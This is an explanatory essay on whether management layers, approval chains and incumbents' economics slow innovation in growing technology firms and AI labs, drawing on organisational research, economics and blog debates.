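# Middle managers, bureaucracy and innovation in growing technology firms and AI labs

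## How growing firms acquire managers, and how innovation is measured

Many people in the technology industry believe that companies lose their inventiveness as they grow. In their view, a young firm moves quickly because its founders and engineers settle things among themselves. As the firm grows, it adds middle managers, who stand between the top executives and the people doing the work. These managers bring approvals, plans and a preference for safe projects. The firm keeps improving what it already has (incremental innovation) but stops pursuing products or methods that are new to it and may well fail (exploratory innovation). Some economists agree that large firms avoid radical projects, but blame the profits those firms earn from existing products. Other researchers think instead that innovation needs managers and written rules.

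People now ask the same question about frontier labs, the companies or company units that train the most capable AI models. Several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, grew from hundreds of staff to thousands within a few years. If growth makes a lab slower or less willing to take risks, that affects which labs lead the field. Growth may also affect safety, because a chain of approval that delays good products can also stop dangerous ones.

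### Why growth adds layers

A manager can supervise only a limited number of people. Organisational researchers call the number who report directly to one manager the span of control, and they call each level of managers, including the chief executive, a management layer. Suppose every manager has a span of seven. The chief executive directs seven managers, who direct 49 more, who direct 343 people doing the work. That firm has three management layers and 400 people. In general, a firm with span *s* and *L* management layers has 1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*^*L* people.

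| Management layers | Managers | People doing the work | Total | Possible pairs of colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 343 | 400 | 79,800 |
| 4 | 400 | 2,401 | 2,801 | 3,921,400 |
| 5 | 2,801 | 16,807 | 19,608 | 192,227,028 |

Managers make up about one person in seven in every row, so growth by itself does not raise their share of this imaginary firm. But it does lengthen the chain of command. An engineer's proposal passes through two managers before reaching the chief executive in the firm of 400, and through four in the firm of 19,608.

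The last column shows why firms accept this. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a sevenfold rise in headcount multiplies the pairs by about 49. Ten people can keep track of their 45 relationships, but 400 people have 79,800, which is too many to track. A hierarchy lets them coordinate through 399 reporting lines instead. A firm can also shorten the chain by flattening, which means removing layers or widening spans. At a span of 14, three management layers hold 2,955 people, so a firm of 2,801 could drop one of its four layers, but each manager would have half as much time for each subordinate.

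Real firms do not all hire a manager at the same headcount. Lawrence and Poliquin (2023), in *The growth of hierarchy in organizations*, investigated why, using a compulsory Brazilian survey of all formal employers. They followed more than three million firms founded between 2003 and 2014, and counted a firm as adding a layer when it took on its first manager who was not there when it opened. Only 15% ever did. Most of the others closed or stayed tiny, and the median firm that survived ten years had four employees. Among survivors, about 25% had added a layer by their fifth year and about 35% by their tenth.

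Lawrence and Poliquin's main analysis covered the 1,971,615 firms with more than one non-managerial employee and estimated the chance that a firm would hire its first such manager in a given quarter. They held constant the industry, the region and the founders' schooling, experience and earlier pay. Size was the strongest pressure towards hierarchy. Going from two employees to eight raised the quarterly chance from 1.15% to 3.18%. The variety of jobs also mattered. A restaurant that employs a parking attendant, for example, has a wider range of knowledge to coordinate than one with the same number of staff but no attendant. Firms near the top of the range for number of occupations were about 25% more likely to hire a manager in a quarter than firms near the bottom. Common experience lowered the chance, by about 16% where employees did very similar tasks and by about 11% where many of them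 had worked together before.

These are correlations, and a founder who already plans to hire a manager may recruit a more varied staff at the same time. Lawrence and Poliquin measured the staff one quarter earlier, which only partly addresses this problem. They also do not extend their numbers to large firms with several divisions, though they expect varied knowledge to cause similar trouble there. If they are right, a lab that adds lawyers, salespeople and chip designers to its researchers will need managers sooner than a lab of equal size that employs only researchers.

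*The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) examines what happens inside a firm when it adds a layer of management. It uses records from 2002 to 2007 that cover about 90% of the value added in French manufacturing. Employees are sorted by occupation into up to four layers: clerks and manual workers, supervisors, senior staff, and owners or directors who draw a wage. The bottom layer does the work, so a four-layer firm has three layers of management. From one year to the next, 12.65% of firms added at least one layer, 13.68% dropped at least one, and the rest kept the same number. The firms that added layers had already been growing faster than comparable firms for two years.

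Caliendo and colleagues explain this with a theory about who solves which problems. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who solves some and passes the remainder further up. An extra layer costs a large salary but allows everyone below it to know less, so it pays only once output is big enough. A firm therefore grows for a while within its existing structure and then reorganises all at once. The theory implies that average pay in the existing layers should fall when a firm adds a layer and rise when it grows without one. Both predictions held, and in firms that added layers, pay in the existing layers fell by 12.2% after adjustment for the general trend. It fell because those firms brought less experienced people into the lower layers, not because they cut anyone's wages.

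A long-serving employee might see that as a decline in talent. The French study cannot show whether it harms innovation, because it neither measures innovation nor isolates the effect of the layers. The theory also may not fit a research lab, since it places the rarest knowledge at the top, while in research the person doing the work often understands the problem better than anyone above them.

### Size, age and layers are different things

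In Brazil, larger firms were more likely to hire a first manager, but the chance of doing so in a given quarter fell with age, from 3.42% for the youngest firms to 0.90% for the oldest, other things equal. Some of that fall is probably sorting, since the firms that most need a manager hire one early and drop out of the group still without one. Popular accounts of corporate decline don't separate size, age and layers of management, because many famous firms became larger, older and more hierarchical at the same time.

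Firms also sometimes lose layers of management. Caliendo and colleagues cite research by Rajan and Wulf on 300 large American firms, where chief executives took on more direct subordinates between 1986 and 1998 and the number of layers between them and their division heads fell. The average French manufacturer also became slightly flatter between 2002 and 2007.

Each of these causes would call for a different remedy. If managers slow a firm down, removing layers of management should speed it up. If a large firm holds back to protect its existing profits, it could still do so after dismissing every middle manager. If the problem comes with age, through settled habits and long-standing customers, a lab founded a few years ago may not face it for some time, even if it employs many people.

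### Three older accounts of bureaucracy and innovation

When people complain of bureaucracy, they mean more than layers of management. In organisational research, bureaucracy is a neutral term for organisation by fixed roles, written rules and a chain of approval. This usage goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920. In *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, he describes offices with set duties, supervision of lower offices by higher ones, written files and general rules that an official can learn. The fuller extract in Hurst (2019), in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*, adds expert training and work that takes up the official's full capacity. Weber meant this to cover private companies as well as the state. He contrasted bureaucracy with the practice of rulers who gave out tasks case by case to companions and servants, which is similar to how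 some founders run a company of twenty people. He thought bureaucracy was technically superior to the alternatives and counted speed among its merits.

Later researchers split Weber's picture of bureaucracy into parts they could measure separately. Formalisation is the degree to which written rules and procedures govern the work. Centralisation is the degree to which people at the top keep decisions for themselves. A firm can have a lot of one and little of the other, for instance when a detailed safety procedure leaves the final decision to the team that runs the experiment.

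Weber described administration, while the economist Joseph Schumpeter asked who produces new things. Many later writers think he gave two answers. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, published in German in 1911, he credited innovation to bold individual entrepreneurs. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that teams of trained specialists were taking over and that "innovation itself is being reduced to routine". He compared entrepreneurs to generals, whose presence on the battlefield could decide a battle in Napoleon's time but who were becoming office workers. The usual account is that he changed his mind after seeing large American corporations up close.

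That account is probably wrong. Langlois (2002), in *Schumpeter and the Obsolescence of the Entrepreneur*, points out that the 1934 English translation of the earlier book already contains the prediction and even the comparison with the military commander. The translation is based on a German revision of 1926, about five years before Schumpeter moved to the United States. Langlois (2026) traces the idea back further, to an essay on socialism from 1920–21. Schumpeter did change his definition of the entrepreneur after 1911, from a rare type of person to a type of action, which an organisation could perform. Langlois also thinks that the prediction failed. Schumpeter assumed that scientific calculation could replace practical, local knowledge of what customers might want and which techniques might combine, and Langlois thinks it cannot.

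The sociologist Tom Burns and the psychologist G. M. Stalker studied British industrial firms, many of them in electronics. *The Management of Innovation* (Burns and Stalker, 1961) describes two extremes in how such firms were run, whereas Schumpeter had written about the large firm as one thing. In a "mechanistic" firm, each person has a defined task, instructions pass down the hierarchy, and only those at the top are supposed to have an overall view of the firm. In an "organic" firm, people keep redefining their tasks together, they communicate sideways by consulting one another, and authority on each matter goes to whoever knows most about it. Burns and Stalker thought the mechanistic form suited stable conditions and the organic form suited changing ones, where new problems do not fit anybody's job description. One design engineer told them that when designers hand a finished design to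 production, the two sides play "tennis games" with the responsibility for faults.

Burns and Stalker concluded that "there is no optimum type of management system", only a better or worse fit with the rate of change in a firm's market and technology. A single company may use both systems at once. They did not intend this as a case against managers. Organic firms still have ranks, and senior people often take the lead. Such firms also ask more of their staff, many of whom feel anxious about what they should be doing and long for it to be defined more clearly.

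### How researchers measure innovation

For Schumpeter, the entrepreneur's job was to get a new thing made, sold and accepted, not necessarily to invent it. Most available statistics measure either inventions or sales, and few track an idea from invention to sale.

Patents are the most common measure, because patent offices keep dated public records that name the owner. Patent counts leave out whatever a firm keeps secret, much software, and most improvements in how people work. They also depend on lawyers, since a company that opens a patent department may double its filings without having any more ideas than before, and large companies are the ones with patent departments. *Comparing Organisational Patterns for Innovation Between Scottish and French Firms*, a small study of ten companies, questions both patent applications and research spending as measures of a firm's capacity to innovate,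 and relies on questionnaires and interviews about how ideas reach the market.

Most patents are worth little and a few are worth a great deal, so many researchers weight each patent by its citations, the number of later patents or papers that refer to it. Weighted counts reflect importance better than simple counts, but citations take years to accumulate and favour patents in crowded fields. A firm with thousands of patents can also raise its own count by citing itself.

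Comparisons between large and small firms often use output per research dollar, but total output can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a firm raises its research budget from $10 million to $100 million and its yearly patents rise from 20 to 100. It now produces five times as many patents, but half as many per dollar. Someone could use this example to argue that growth kills innovation or that it does the reverse, depending on which figure they quote. Output per dollar also favors small firms because research budgets leave out founders' unpaid work.

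None of these figures separates exploratory work from incremental work very well. Measures of novelty are meant to do so, for example by checking whether a patent combines technical fields that no earlier patent had combined. They can identify an unusual idea but don't measure whether it was a good one. Sales of new products come closer to what Schumpeter meant by innovation, and firms often report in surveys what share of their revenue comes from products introduced in the past few years. These shares reflect marketing as well as originality, because a large firm can sell an imitation through its existing shops while a small one fails to sell the original. They also leave out research that has not yet become a product.

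Nearly every measure of innovation works poorly for frontier labs. A lab that keeps a training method secret produces no patent or paper on it. Its models' scores on public tests are easier to observe, but they rise with the computing power the lab can buy as well as with its staff's ideas.

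## The view that management layers slow innovation

People who blame management layers for slow innovation have different complaints. Some think a long chain of approval rejects too many good projects, and others think it mostly delays them. Still others think middle managers lose touch with the work, or come to care more about promotion than their projects. The complaints about approval would apply even if every manager were honest and capable, while the others depend on what managers know and want.

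### Approvals in series

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) point out in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that anyone who judges projects will sometimes reject good ones and sometimes accept bad ones. How often an organisation makes each error depends partly on its members' judgment and partly on how it combines their decisions. Sah and Stiglitz compared two extremes. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from the lower level and then from the level above. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve a project alone, so a project that one person rejects can still go ahead if another approves it.

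Suppose a firm's staff make 100 proposals a year, of which 10 would succeed. Each reviewer independently approves 90% of the good proposals and 40% of the bad ones. With one reviewer, the firm starts 9 good projects and 36 bad ones. If four reviewers must all agree, a good proposal has about a 66% chance of approval (0.9⁴) and a bad one about a 2.6% chance (0.4⁴), so the firm starts about 6.6 good projects and 2.3 bad ones.

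| Reviewers who must all agree | Good projects started | Bad projects started | Adding the last reviewer pays if a success is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 36.0 | 54 times the cost of a failure |
| 2 | 8.1 | 14.4 | 24 times |
| 3 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 11 times |
| 4 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 5 times |

Compared with a single reviewer, the chain of four loses 2.4 successes, more than a quarter of the total. Frustrated employees notice this loss, but the chain also prevents 33.7 failures. The exchange is bad only if the gain from a success is more than about 14 times the loss from a failure.

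The last column comes from comparing each row with the one above it. Suppose *G* proposals are good and *B* are bad, and each reviewer passes a share *g* of the good ones and *b* of the bad ones. Adding a reviewer to a chain of *n* loses *G*·*g*ⁿ·(1 − *g*) successes and prevents *B*·*b*ⁿ·(1 − *b*) failures. With each added reviewer, the number of failures prevented shrinks much faster than the number of successes lost, because earlier reviewers have already removed most of the bad proposals. A firm can therefore have too many reviewers even where four are better than one. For example, if a success is worth ten times the cost of a failure, four reviewers are better than one, but three are better than four.

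So the right length for the chain depends on what the firm is deciding. A small experiment might take a few weeks of one researcher's time and occasionally lead to a new product line, so the gain from a success is far more than 54 times the loss from a failure. In that case even one reviewer is too many. Releasing a product that could injure its users justifies a longer chain, because one failure may cost more than several successes bring in. A frontier lab makes both kinds of decision, and it could reasonably let researchers start small experiments freely while requiring many approvals to release a model.

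A polyarchy, in which any one of the four reviewers can approve a proposal, rejects fewer good projects than a long chain but accepts more bad ones. Practically all 10 good projects go ahead, along with 78 of the 90 bad ones. This beats the chain of four only if the gain from a success is more than about 22 times the loss from a failure. The market for start-up funding works roughly this way. A founder can approach many investors and needs only one to agree, whereas an employee with the same idea needs every manager in the chain to agree. This is a good reason to expect many small firms to produce more strange ideas, and more failures, than one large firm.

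Firms also have options between these extremes. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz added committees, which approve a project when enough members support it, and included the cost of evaluation. With the same four reviewers, a committee that needs three votes would start 9.5 good projects and 16.1 bad ones, which is better on both counts than a single reviewer. But all four members would have to read all 100 proposals, making 400 readings. The chain needs only about 181, because each reviewer reads only the proposals that earlier reviewers approved. A firm short of expert time may therefore choose the chain, even though it loses more good projects.

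All these figures assume that the reviewers judge independently, which managers in one chain of command may not do. If each of them guesses what the chief executive will like, four approvals filter out no more projects than one would, and the extra layers only add delay. The figures also assume that good projects are all equally easy to recognise. Suppose that each reviewer passes 90% of good incremental projects but only 60% of good exploratory ones, because there is less evidence for something new. With one reviewer, a good incremental project is 1.5 times as likely to be approved as a good exploratory one. With four, it is about five times as likely, since 66% of the good incremental projects survive and only 13% of the exploratory ones. This could explain how a firm full of sensible people ends up improving what it already sells, but the assumption that reviewers are worse at recognising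 good exploratory projects needs separate evidence.

The number of approvals can also differ from the number of management layers. A firm with six layers may let a team leader start a project alone, while a firm with three may require its founder to approve every purchase. Sah and Stiglitz's argument is at least as much about centralisation as about the length of the hierarchy.

### Delay

The example above leaves out the time that approvals take. Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, thinks this time dominates everything else. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026), a post on his blog, apenwarr, he proposes that each layer of approval makes a process take ten times as long. He counts elapsed time rather than effort, and almost all of the extra time is waiting.

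Pennarun gives the example of a simple bug fix that takes a programmer 30 minutes. If a colleague has to review the code, the fix takes about five hours. If a team of architects must first approve a design document, it takes about a week. If another team also has to fit the work into its schedule, it takes three months. One more step would make it two and a half years, about as long as Pennarun says he waits to change the direction of his own company's product.

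The evidence for the rule is thin. Pennarun heard it from someone decades ago and has found it true whenever he has looked. He knows of no theoretical basis for it and gives no records of how long real projects took.

Queueing theory partly supports this view. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random, one person handles them in turn, and handling times vary at random. The average time from arrival to completion is the average handling time divided by the share of the day that the person is free. If a reviewer needs an average of 15 minutes per request, requests take 150 minutes on average to come back when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, compared with 30 minutes when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time. Busy reviewers can therefore cause long delays without being slow or obstructive.

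But this gives ten times the reviewer's own handling time, not ten times the total delay up to that point. A second, equally busy reviewer would add another 150 minutes, which only doubles the wait. For the delay to grow tenfold at every step, each reviewer would have to take about ten times as long as the previous one. Something like that could happen if many requests went up the hierarchy, because with a span of seven each level has one-seventh as many managers to handle them as the level below. Most firms prevent this by settling minor requests lower down. Delay could plausibly grow faster than the number of approvals, but a constant factor of ten is a guess.

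It is also unclear whether Pennarun's examples concern management layers. A colleague who reviews code is a peer, and a team of architects or a neighbouring team is usually beside a programmer in the hierarchy, not above. In binjip978's Lobsters thread on the essay, a programmer objected that no manager or chief technology officer had ever re-reviewed code that a colleague had already reviewed. The programmer added that review also spreads knowledge of the code, so the firm can cope when somebody leaves. If most of the waiting is for other teams, removing a layer of managers would not eliminate it, and might lengthen it if those managers had decided whose work came first.

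AI coding tools make Pennarun more worried about approvals. If an AI system writes the bug fix in three minutes instead of 30, the reviewer still takes five hours, so the total time falls by less than a tenth. AI might also cut a week's work on a large project to two hours, but the result is too big to review at once. The programmer has to split it into pieces that each wait five hours for review, and then someone objects that nobody approved a design. Pennarun expects the project to take about a week again.

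Pennarun doesn't conclude that firms should stop reviewing. In his view, they add layers because mistakes become more expensive as a company grows, until the average new feature adds less value than its bugs destroy. This is close to the trade-off in Sah and Stiglitz, with the cost of failure rising as the firm gets larger. But Pennarun disputes that repeated inspection prevents many failures. If every inspection caught 90% of defects, two in a row would leave only 1%, but he thinks people behave differently when they know someone else will check. The first inspectors relax because there is a second team, the second team is reluctant to show up the first, and the people doing the work leave defects for both to find.

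Suppose that each of the four reviewers in the earlier example becomes less careful because there are three others, and passes 97% of good proposals and 80% of bad ones. Together they would pass 8.9 good projects and 36.9 bad ones, which is slightly worse on both counts than one careful reviewer, and they would take longer. The value of adding reviewers therefore depends on whether they stay careful. Pennarun argues from the experience of car manufacturers. Toyota removed its separate inspection stage and gave every worker a button to stop the production line. American manufacturers installed the same buttons, but their workers didn't press them because they were afraid of losing their jobs.

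Pennarun wants firms to remove reviews only as they replace them with something better. He says a reviewer who keeps flagging the same mistake should find a way to make it impossible, as programmers did when they wrote tools that format code automatically. He also favours small teams that trust one another and deliver finished components to other teams. He expects start-ups to find this easier than large companies, which depend so heavily on their existing reviews that deleting them would cause chaos.

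A writer on Conffab thinks Pennarun underestimates how much checking AI can take over. The writer argues that the rule may have been true so far, but it depends on people doing the checking, and software increasingly does that too. This is a strong reply where a computer can test whether the work is correct, as with the bug fix. It is weaker for the delay of two and a half years, because the people involved disagree about what the company should build, and no test can settle that.

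### Lost contact with the work

The sociologist Robert Jackall gave reasons to think that managers often understand less than the people below them, and that the hierarchy encourages this. Neither of the previous arguments depends on that claim. His main field sites, which he named in a 2006 interview with Hervé Laroche, were three large American firms in chemicals, textiles and public relations. He published a first essay from the research in 1983 and the book *Moral Mazes* in 1988. He was studying how bureaucracy shapes "moral consciousness", as he put it in *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009), and did not set out to measure innovation.

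Several observations in Jackall's *Moral Mazes* (1988) bear on the view that management layers slow innovation. Jackall describes bosses who push details down to their subordinates, which saves time and spares the boss what Jackall calls "guilty knowledge". A boss asks a subordinate for his best thinking on a problem, then keeps sending it back for improvement until the subordinate arrives at the solution the boss wanted from the start. The boss gets the plan without having to know what harm it will do.

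Jackall also found no system for tracking credit or blame. Managers gained or suffered depending on where they happened to be when something went well or badly, and their own bosses wanted immediate results. One manager told him, "Our horizon is today's lunch." This would strongly discourage exploratory projects, which cost money for years before anyone knows whether they work. A manager who starts one has to answer for the spending now, while the credit goes to whoever holds the job five years later.

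In one episode in the book, a company lost close to $50 million on a failed attempt to put a new production process into use, and, as Jackall puts it, "a circle of blame developed". The researchers said their process had worked at experimental scale and the engineers had built it badly. The engineers said the research had been poor from the start. Burns and Stalker's design engineer had described much the same quarrel between designers and production staff in British firms almost thirty years earlier. If firms never establish why a project failed, they learn little from it, and their managers learn mainly to avoid risky projects.

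Jackall did not think flattening would necessarily help. Promotion in the firms he studied depended on personal ties, and a manager who won a power struggle would bring in colleagues from their old division. Laroche and Jackall discussed whether this had changed in newer, decentralised companies. Jackall had done no extensive fieldwork in them, but his conversations with people who worked there suggested that personal ties might matter even more. He also described a supposedly self-governing organisation of professionals whose chief executive kept setting up committees. The committees produced many reports, but most of their recommendations were quietly dropped, and the chief executive and a small circle went on making the decisions.

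The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz brought the book to many readers in technology. He published a long selection of extracts, *Quotes from Moral Mazes*, in May 2019, and then wrote a book-length series of posts about what he calls "immoral mazes". In the series he tried to explain why the behaviour Jackall described spreads among managers. He argues that many managers compete for a few promotions, and above a certain level everyone assumes they are about equally competent, so results do little to separate them. The managers who put all their effort into being promoted tend to win. They then favour others who do the same, and see anyone who visibly cares about a family, a hobby or the product as an unreliable ally.

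Mowshowitz thinks managers would lose a lot by leaving, because their contacts and knowledge of the firm would be worth little elsewhere, so they keep competing for promotion even when it isn't worth the effort. He also thinks an organisation in this state rarely recovers. In his account, the economy advances because new organisations replace old ones, and he worries that governments now prevent this by rescuing large companies and writing rules that suit them. He advises keeping projects small, having few levels of hierarchy, and making people bear the consequences of their decisions.

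Mowshowitz's claim is much stronger than Jackall's. Jackall observed particular firms, while Mowshowitz proposes a process that should affect large organisations generally. When a reader asked whether he was generalising from unusually bad cases, Mowshowitz said this was certainly possible, and that none of his examples came from technology companies as such.

The number of layers in Jackall's firms is also uncertain. In a discussion of the series, *How many levels of hierarchy are there in their organizations?*, a reader who had seen advance drafts said that Jackall had studied a company with 25 levels. Someone who had worked for 15 years at a giant retail and technology company replied that reporting chains of seven to ten were not uncommon there. An ordinary pyramid could not have 25 management layers. Even if every manager had only two subordinates, a full one would contain 67 million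 people. The figure probably counts ranks or pay grades, several of which can exist at one level of the chain of command, so it doesn't show how many management layers a firm can have before Jackall's problems appear.

In *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* (2023), Raemon, who writes on the rationality forum LessWrong, applies one part of Mowshowitz's argument to a firm as it grows. In the simplest firm, a chief executive directs someone who makes widgets. The executive can see whether the company makes money, and the widget-maker can see whether the widgets work, so both find out quickly when they are wrong.

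Raemon then adds one middle manager, who neither makes widgets nor answers directly for the company's strategy. This person gets weaker feedback but still talks to both of the others every day. As the firm hires more widget-makers, it needs two middle managers, who start talking to each other and form their own culture. With two layers of middle managers, the upper layer knows only what the lower one reports, so it looks for visible signs of progress when deciding whom to promote. The lower managers learn to produce those signs whether or not the work is going well. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people are rewarded for it.

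In a firm with three layers of middle managers, those in the central layer never talk to anyone who deals directly with a real problem. Counting the chief executive, such a firm has four management layers, and if each manager has seven direct reports, it has 2,801 people. Only 49 of them are in the central layer, but every proposal from front-line workers to the chief executive, and every report on how it went, must pass through one of those 49. Several frontier labs have reached this size.

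"Recursive" in the title refers to what happens as each group of managers hires the next. At first, people do things that look valuable instead of things that are. Later hires take this for granted and learn to pretend to do things that look valuable. Eventually everyone knows that the reports are a formality, and managers trade favours and loyalty instead. The company keeps earning money from what it built earlier but is hard to steer. If it does change direction, it usually does so through a small department that ignores the rest of the culture. Raemon treats each stage as a separate hypothesis, to be accepted or rejected on its own, and thinks it likely that all of them occur at least sometimes.

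Raemon's examples are mostly second-hand. A manager at Google recommended a project to a friend of Raemon's because it was concrete and would look good for her career, without mentioning whether it was useful. Another friend, at a company of about 500 people, had a manager who distorted the team's figures. She waited months before raising it with the manager's boss, who was too busy to act. The most detailed example is Raemon's own. At Spotify he was building a tool to give new employees the right software and permissions, and found that someone in another office was building something similar. Each wanted their own project to survive. Both continued for about another year, and neither tool was ever quite finished.

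The Spotify story is convincing because it reflects badly on Raemon, who tells it. But the two people in it were rival builders who each found good reasons to continue, not middle managers protecting their positions. A manager with authority over both projects and some knowledge of them could have ended one. So the story fits the view that large firms need better managers about as well as the view that they have too many.

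Raemon thinks the danger is greatest where success is hard to recognise. A widget company will eventually notice if its widgets do not sell, but a group working on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) may go for years without learning whether its research helped. He therefore urged such groups to think hard before growing, and later wrote about the implications for careful AI development. The same reasoning would apply to any exploratory research, since senior managers may not be able to tell a good year from a bad one.

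He also admits that his arguments are "pretty abstract and handwavy". He thinks they are strong enough to make the hypothesis serious, but not strong enough to override people's own work experience. He asks for research on how often these problems occur and how large their effects are, which studies of firms with more and fewer layers can begin to measure.

Readers with management experience gave mixed reports. A former middle manager at Google had seen something close to Raemon's model. Coaching subordinates made the team more productive but did not help the manager's career, because nobody higher up could tell where the improvement came from. To advance, the manager had to spend time on work that senior people would see. Another reader, who had spent about ten years at a company that grew from 3,000 to 10,000 people, had seen little of this. In that reader's experience, most managers did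 reasonable things for the business because playing politics was too much trouble. Problems came when helping the company would have hurt a manager personally, as with Raemon's tool at Spotify.

An engineer at a growing start-up also saw few mazes, and thought a young company would quickly notice anyone who contributed nothing. But the engineer spent a lot of time presenting good projects in the terms the company's planning process rewarded, and valuable projects sometimes lost out because nobody could present them that way. This problem is milder than the one Mowshowitz describes and can arise without bad motives. It may be more relevant to innovation, though, because new kinds of project are the hardest to fit into existing measures.

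An engineer who had worked in several parts of one of the largest technology companies objected that the maze model treats big firms as too uniform. Some divisions were bad and others worked well, and good engineers moved to the better ones. This could make a company look healthier than it is, at least to engineers good enough to choose where they work. These reports are not a representative sample, because people who hate large companies tend to leave them, and people who enjoyed reading about mazes are more likely to comment.

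One commenter asked why large companies' products keep improving if the companies are so dysfunctional. Laptops get faster and medicines get better, and large firms make most of them. Another reader replied that managers who need visible signs of progress can be expected to produce small improvements, and that the loss is in bigger advances that never happen. This reconciles the theory with the improvements but makes it harder to test, because nobody can count the products a company failed to invent.

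Chief executives can also bypass the layers of management. Some hold regular meetings with people two levels below them. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, was known for forwarding customers' complaints to his executives with only a question mark added, including one about how long it took to find a certain type of screw on the site. A chief executive can check only a tiny share of a company's work this way, but managers who do not know what will be checked have more reason to report honestly. Raemon's model leaves out such checks because information in it travels only from one layer to the next.

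### Careers against projects

Mowshowitz and Raemon both assume that at some point a career in the hierarchy becomes more attractive than the work itself. Safi Bahcall, a physicist by training, tried to calculate when this happens. In his *Harvard Business Review* article *The Innovation Equation* and his book *Loonshots*, both published in 2019, he asks why companies with good people and a good culture suddenly start to reject new ideas. He compares this to water freezing, when the same molecules start to behave as a solid below a certain temperature. He thinks that once a firm passes a certain size, its incentives similarly change how employees behave, so its structure may matter more than its culture.

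Bahcall calls risky, easily dismissed ideas "loonshots" and low-risk extensions of existing products "franchises", which correspond roughly to exploratory and incremental innovation. His formula gives the largest number of people, *M*, who can work together before office politics pays better than project work:

*M* ≈ *E* × *S*² × *F* ÷ *G*

Mental Models 4 Life's *Safi Bahcall's Innovation Equation* (2021) defines the four quantities on the right:

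- *E*, the equity fraction, is the share of a person's pay that depends on the quality of their work, for example through shares or a bonus.
- *S* is the average span of control.
- *F*, organisational fitness, is the return that people get from effort on their work divided by the return they get from effort on politics. It rises when their skills suit their tasks, and falls when lobbying helps to win promotions.
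- *G* is the average rise in salary that comes with a promotion.

For a typical company, the blog assumes that half of pay depends on performance, each manager has six direct reports, each promotion raises pay by 12%, and work and politics bring equal returns. This gives 0.5 × 6² × 1 ÷ 0.12 = 150 people.

The formula implies that, in a firm of *N* people, employees gain more from work than from politics as long as *E* × *S*² × *F* ÷ *N* is greater than *G*. As the firm grows, each person's effort has a smaller effect on the result, so the left side shrinks, while *G*, the pay rise that comes with a promotion, stays the same. Above the size at which the two sides are equal, an ambitious employee gains more by impressing the boss than by improving the product.

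Each quantity suggests a change a company could make. Smaller raises on promotion would leave people less to gain from politics, and tying more of their pay to their projects would give them more to gain from work. A wider span also means fewer management jobs to compete for, according to Shortform's summary of the book, *Balancing Growth and Continued Innovation*. Span has the strongest effect because the formula squares it, so going from six direct subordinates to 12 raises the limit from 150 people to 600. Acquisition Talk's *Loonshots, moonshots, and management* (2019) stresses that Bahcall has no single number at which a firm stops innovating, because companies can move the threshold, much as salt lowers the freezing point of water.

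The main weakness of Bahcall's formula is that it comes from a simple model of incentives rather than from data, as Mental Models 4 Life notes. A reviewer at Rational Walk at first distrusted the borrowing from physics and mentioned "physics envy", the wish to find more order in human affairs than there is, but came to think that Bahcall makes a strong case. However, the support is a set of case studies, and an author can choose companies that fit a theory. A company that stopped innovating after it grew may also have done so for other reasons.

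The figure of 150 also depends heavily on the inputs. It assumes that half of pay depends on performance, which is a large share. At 10%, with everything else the same, the limit falls to 30 people, and many larger firms have plainly kept inventing things. *F* is even less certain, because there is no agreed way to measure it. Mental Models 4 Life applies the formula to universities by setting *F* at 5 and counting prestige as part of academics' pay, which gives a limit of 333 people. For an Australian government agency, different guesses give 83. Mental Models 4 Life finds both results believable, but this is a weak test because the same person chose the inputs. An inventive company with 3,000 employees could also be made to fit the formula by setting its *F* at 20.

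The formula also has no penalty for very wide spans. At a span of 30 it would allow 3,750 people, although a manager with 30 direct reports would have little time for each one. It assumes that everybody wants promotion, but one reader of Mowshowitz's posts preferred hands-on work and held back effort for fear of being promoted into management. Even if Bahcall is right about incentives, it does not follow that a firm would change suddenly, as water does when it freezes. Employees have different pay, skills and prospects, so politics would become worthwhile for them at different times, and the firm would change gradually.

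His general claim about incentives is more plausible than his number. Large raises for promotion probably affect how ambitious people spend their time, and researchers could test this without measuring *F* by comparing similar firms that pay differently for promotion. Taken literally, the formula suggests trouble for frontier labs. A lab with a span of ten, 80% of pay in shares, promotions worth 12% and equal returns to work and politics would reach its limit at about 667 people. That figure may be too high, because *E* is meant to count pay that depends on a person's own work, and a single researcher among several thousand has little effect on the value of the company's shares.

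## The view that large firms avoid radical innovation for economic reasons

Some economists and management researchers think a successful firm would favour incremental work even if it had honest and capable managers, short chains of approval and no office politics, because improving what it already sells is often more profitable than launching something new. A newcomer with no existing business would judge the same new product differently.

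### Profits that a new product would replace

The economist Kenneth Arrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. The monopolist gains only the increase over its existing profit, while the outsider, with no existing profit to lose, gains the whole profit from the invention. Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect.

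An established firm, or incumbent, might earn 100 from its current product. A new product would cost 50 to develop and earn 130, but would make the old one worthless. The incumbent would gain only 30, which is less than the development cost, so sensible executives would turn the project down. A newcomer, or entrant, would gain 130, or 80 after development costs.

At that development cost, the entrant would pursue any product worth more than 50, and the incumbent only one worth more than 150. Both would pursue a product worth 1,000, so the replacement effect gives large firms little reason to avoid the biggest breakthroughs. Arrow's mathematics implies the same, since the monopolist's disadvantage is never larger than its old profit and is proportionally smaller for larger inventions. The effect also does not discourage every exploratory project. If the new product served different customers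 and did not reduce the old sales, the incumbent would gain the full 130.

Arrow's proof covers inventions that lower production costs. New products are more complicated because the incumbent may be able to sell the old product alongside the new one, as Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. If the incumbent kept 40 of its old profit from customers who wanted a cheaper version, it would gain 70 and the project would be worth doing. *Product Innovation Incentives* describes a market in which a monopolist has a stronger incentive than a competing firm to introduce a new product, provided the new product is the better one. Arrow himself argued that large firms might take more risks, because a company with many projects, each small compared with its revenue, can absorb the failures.

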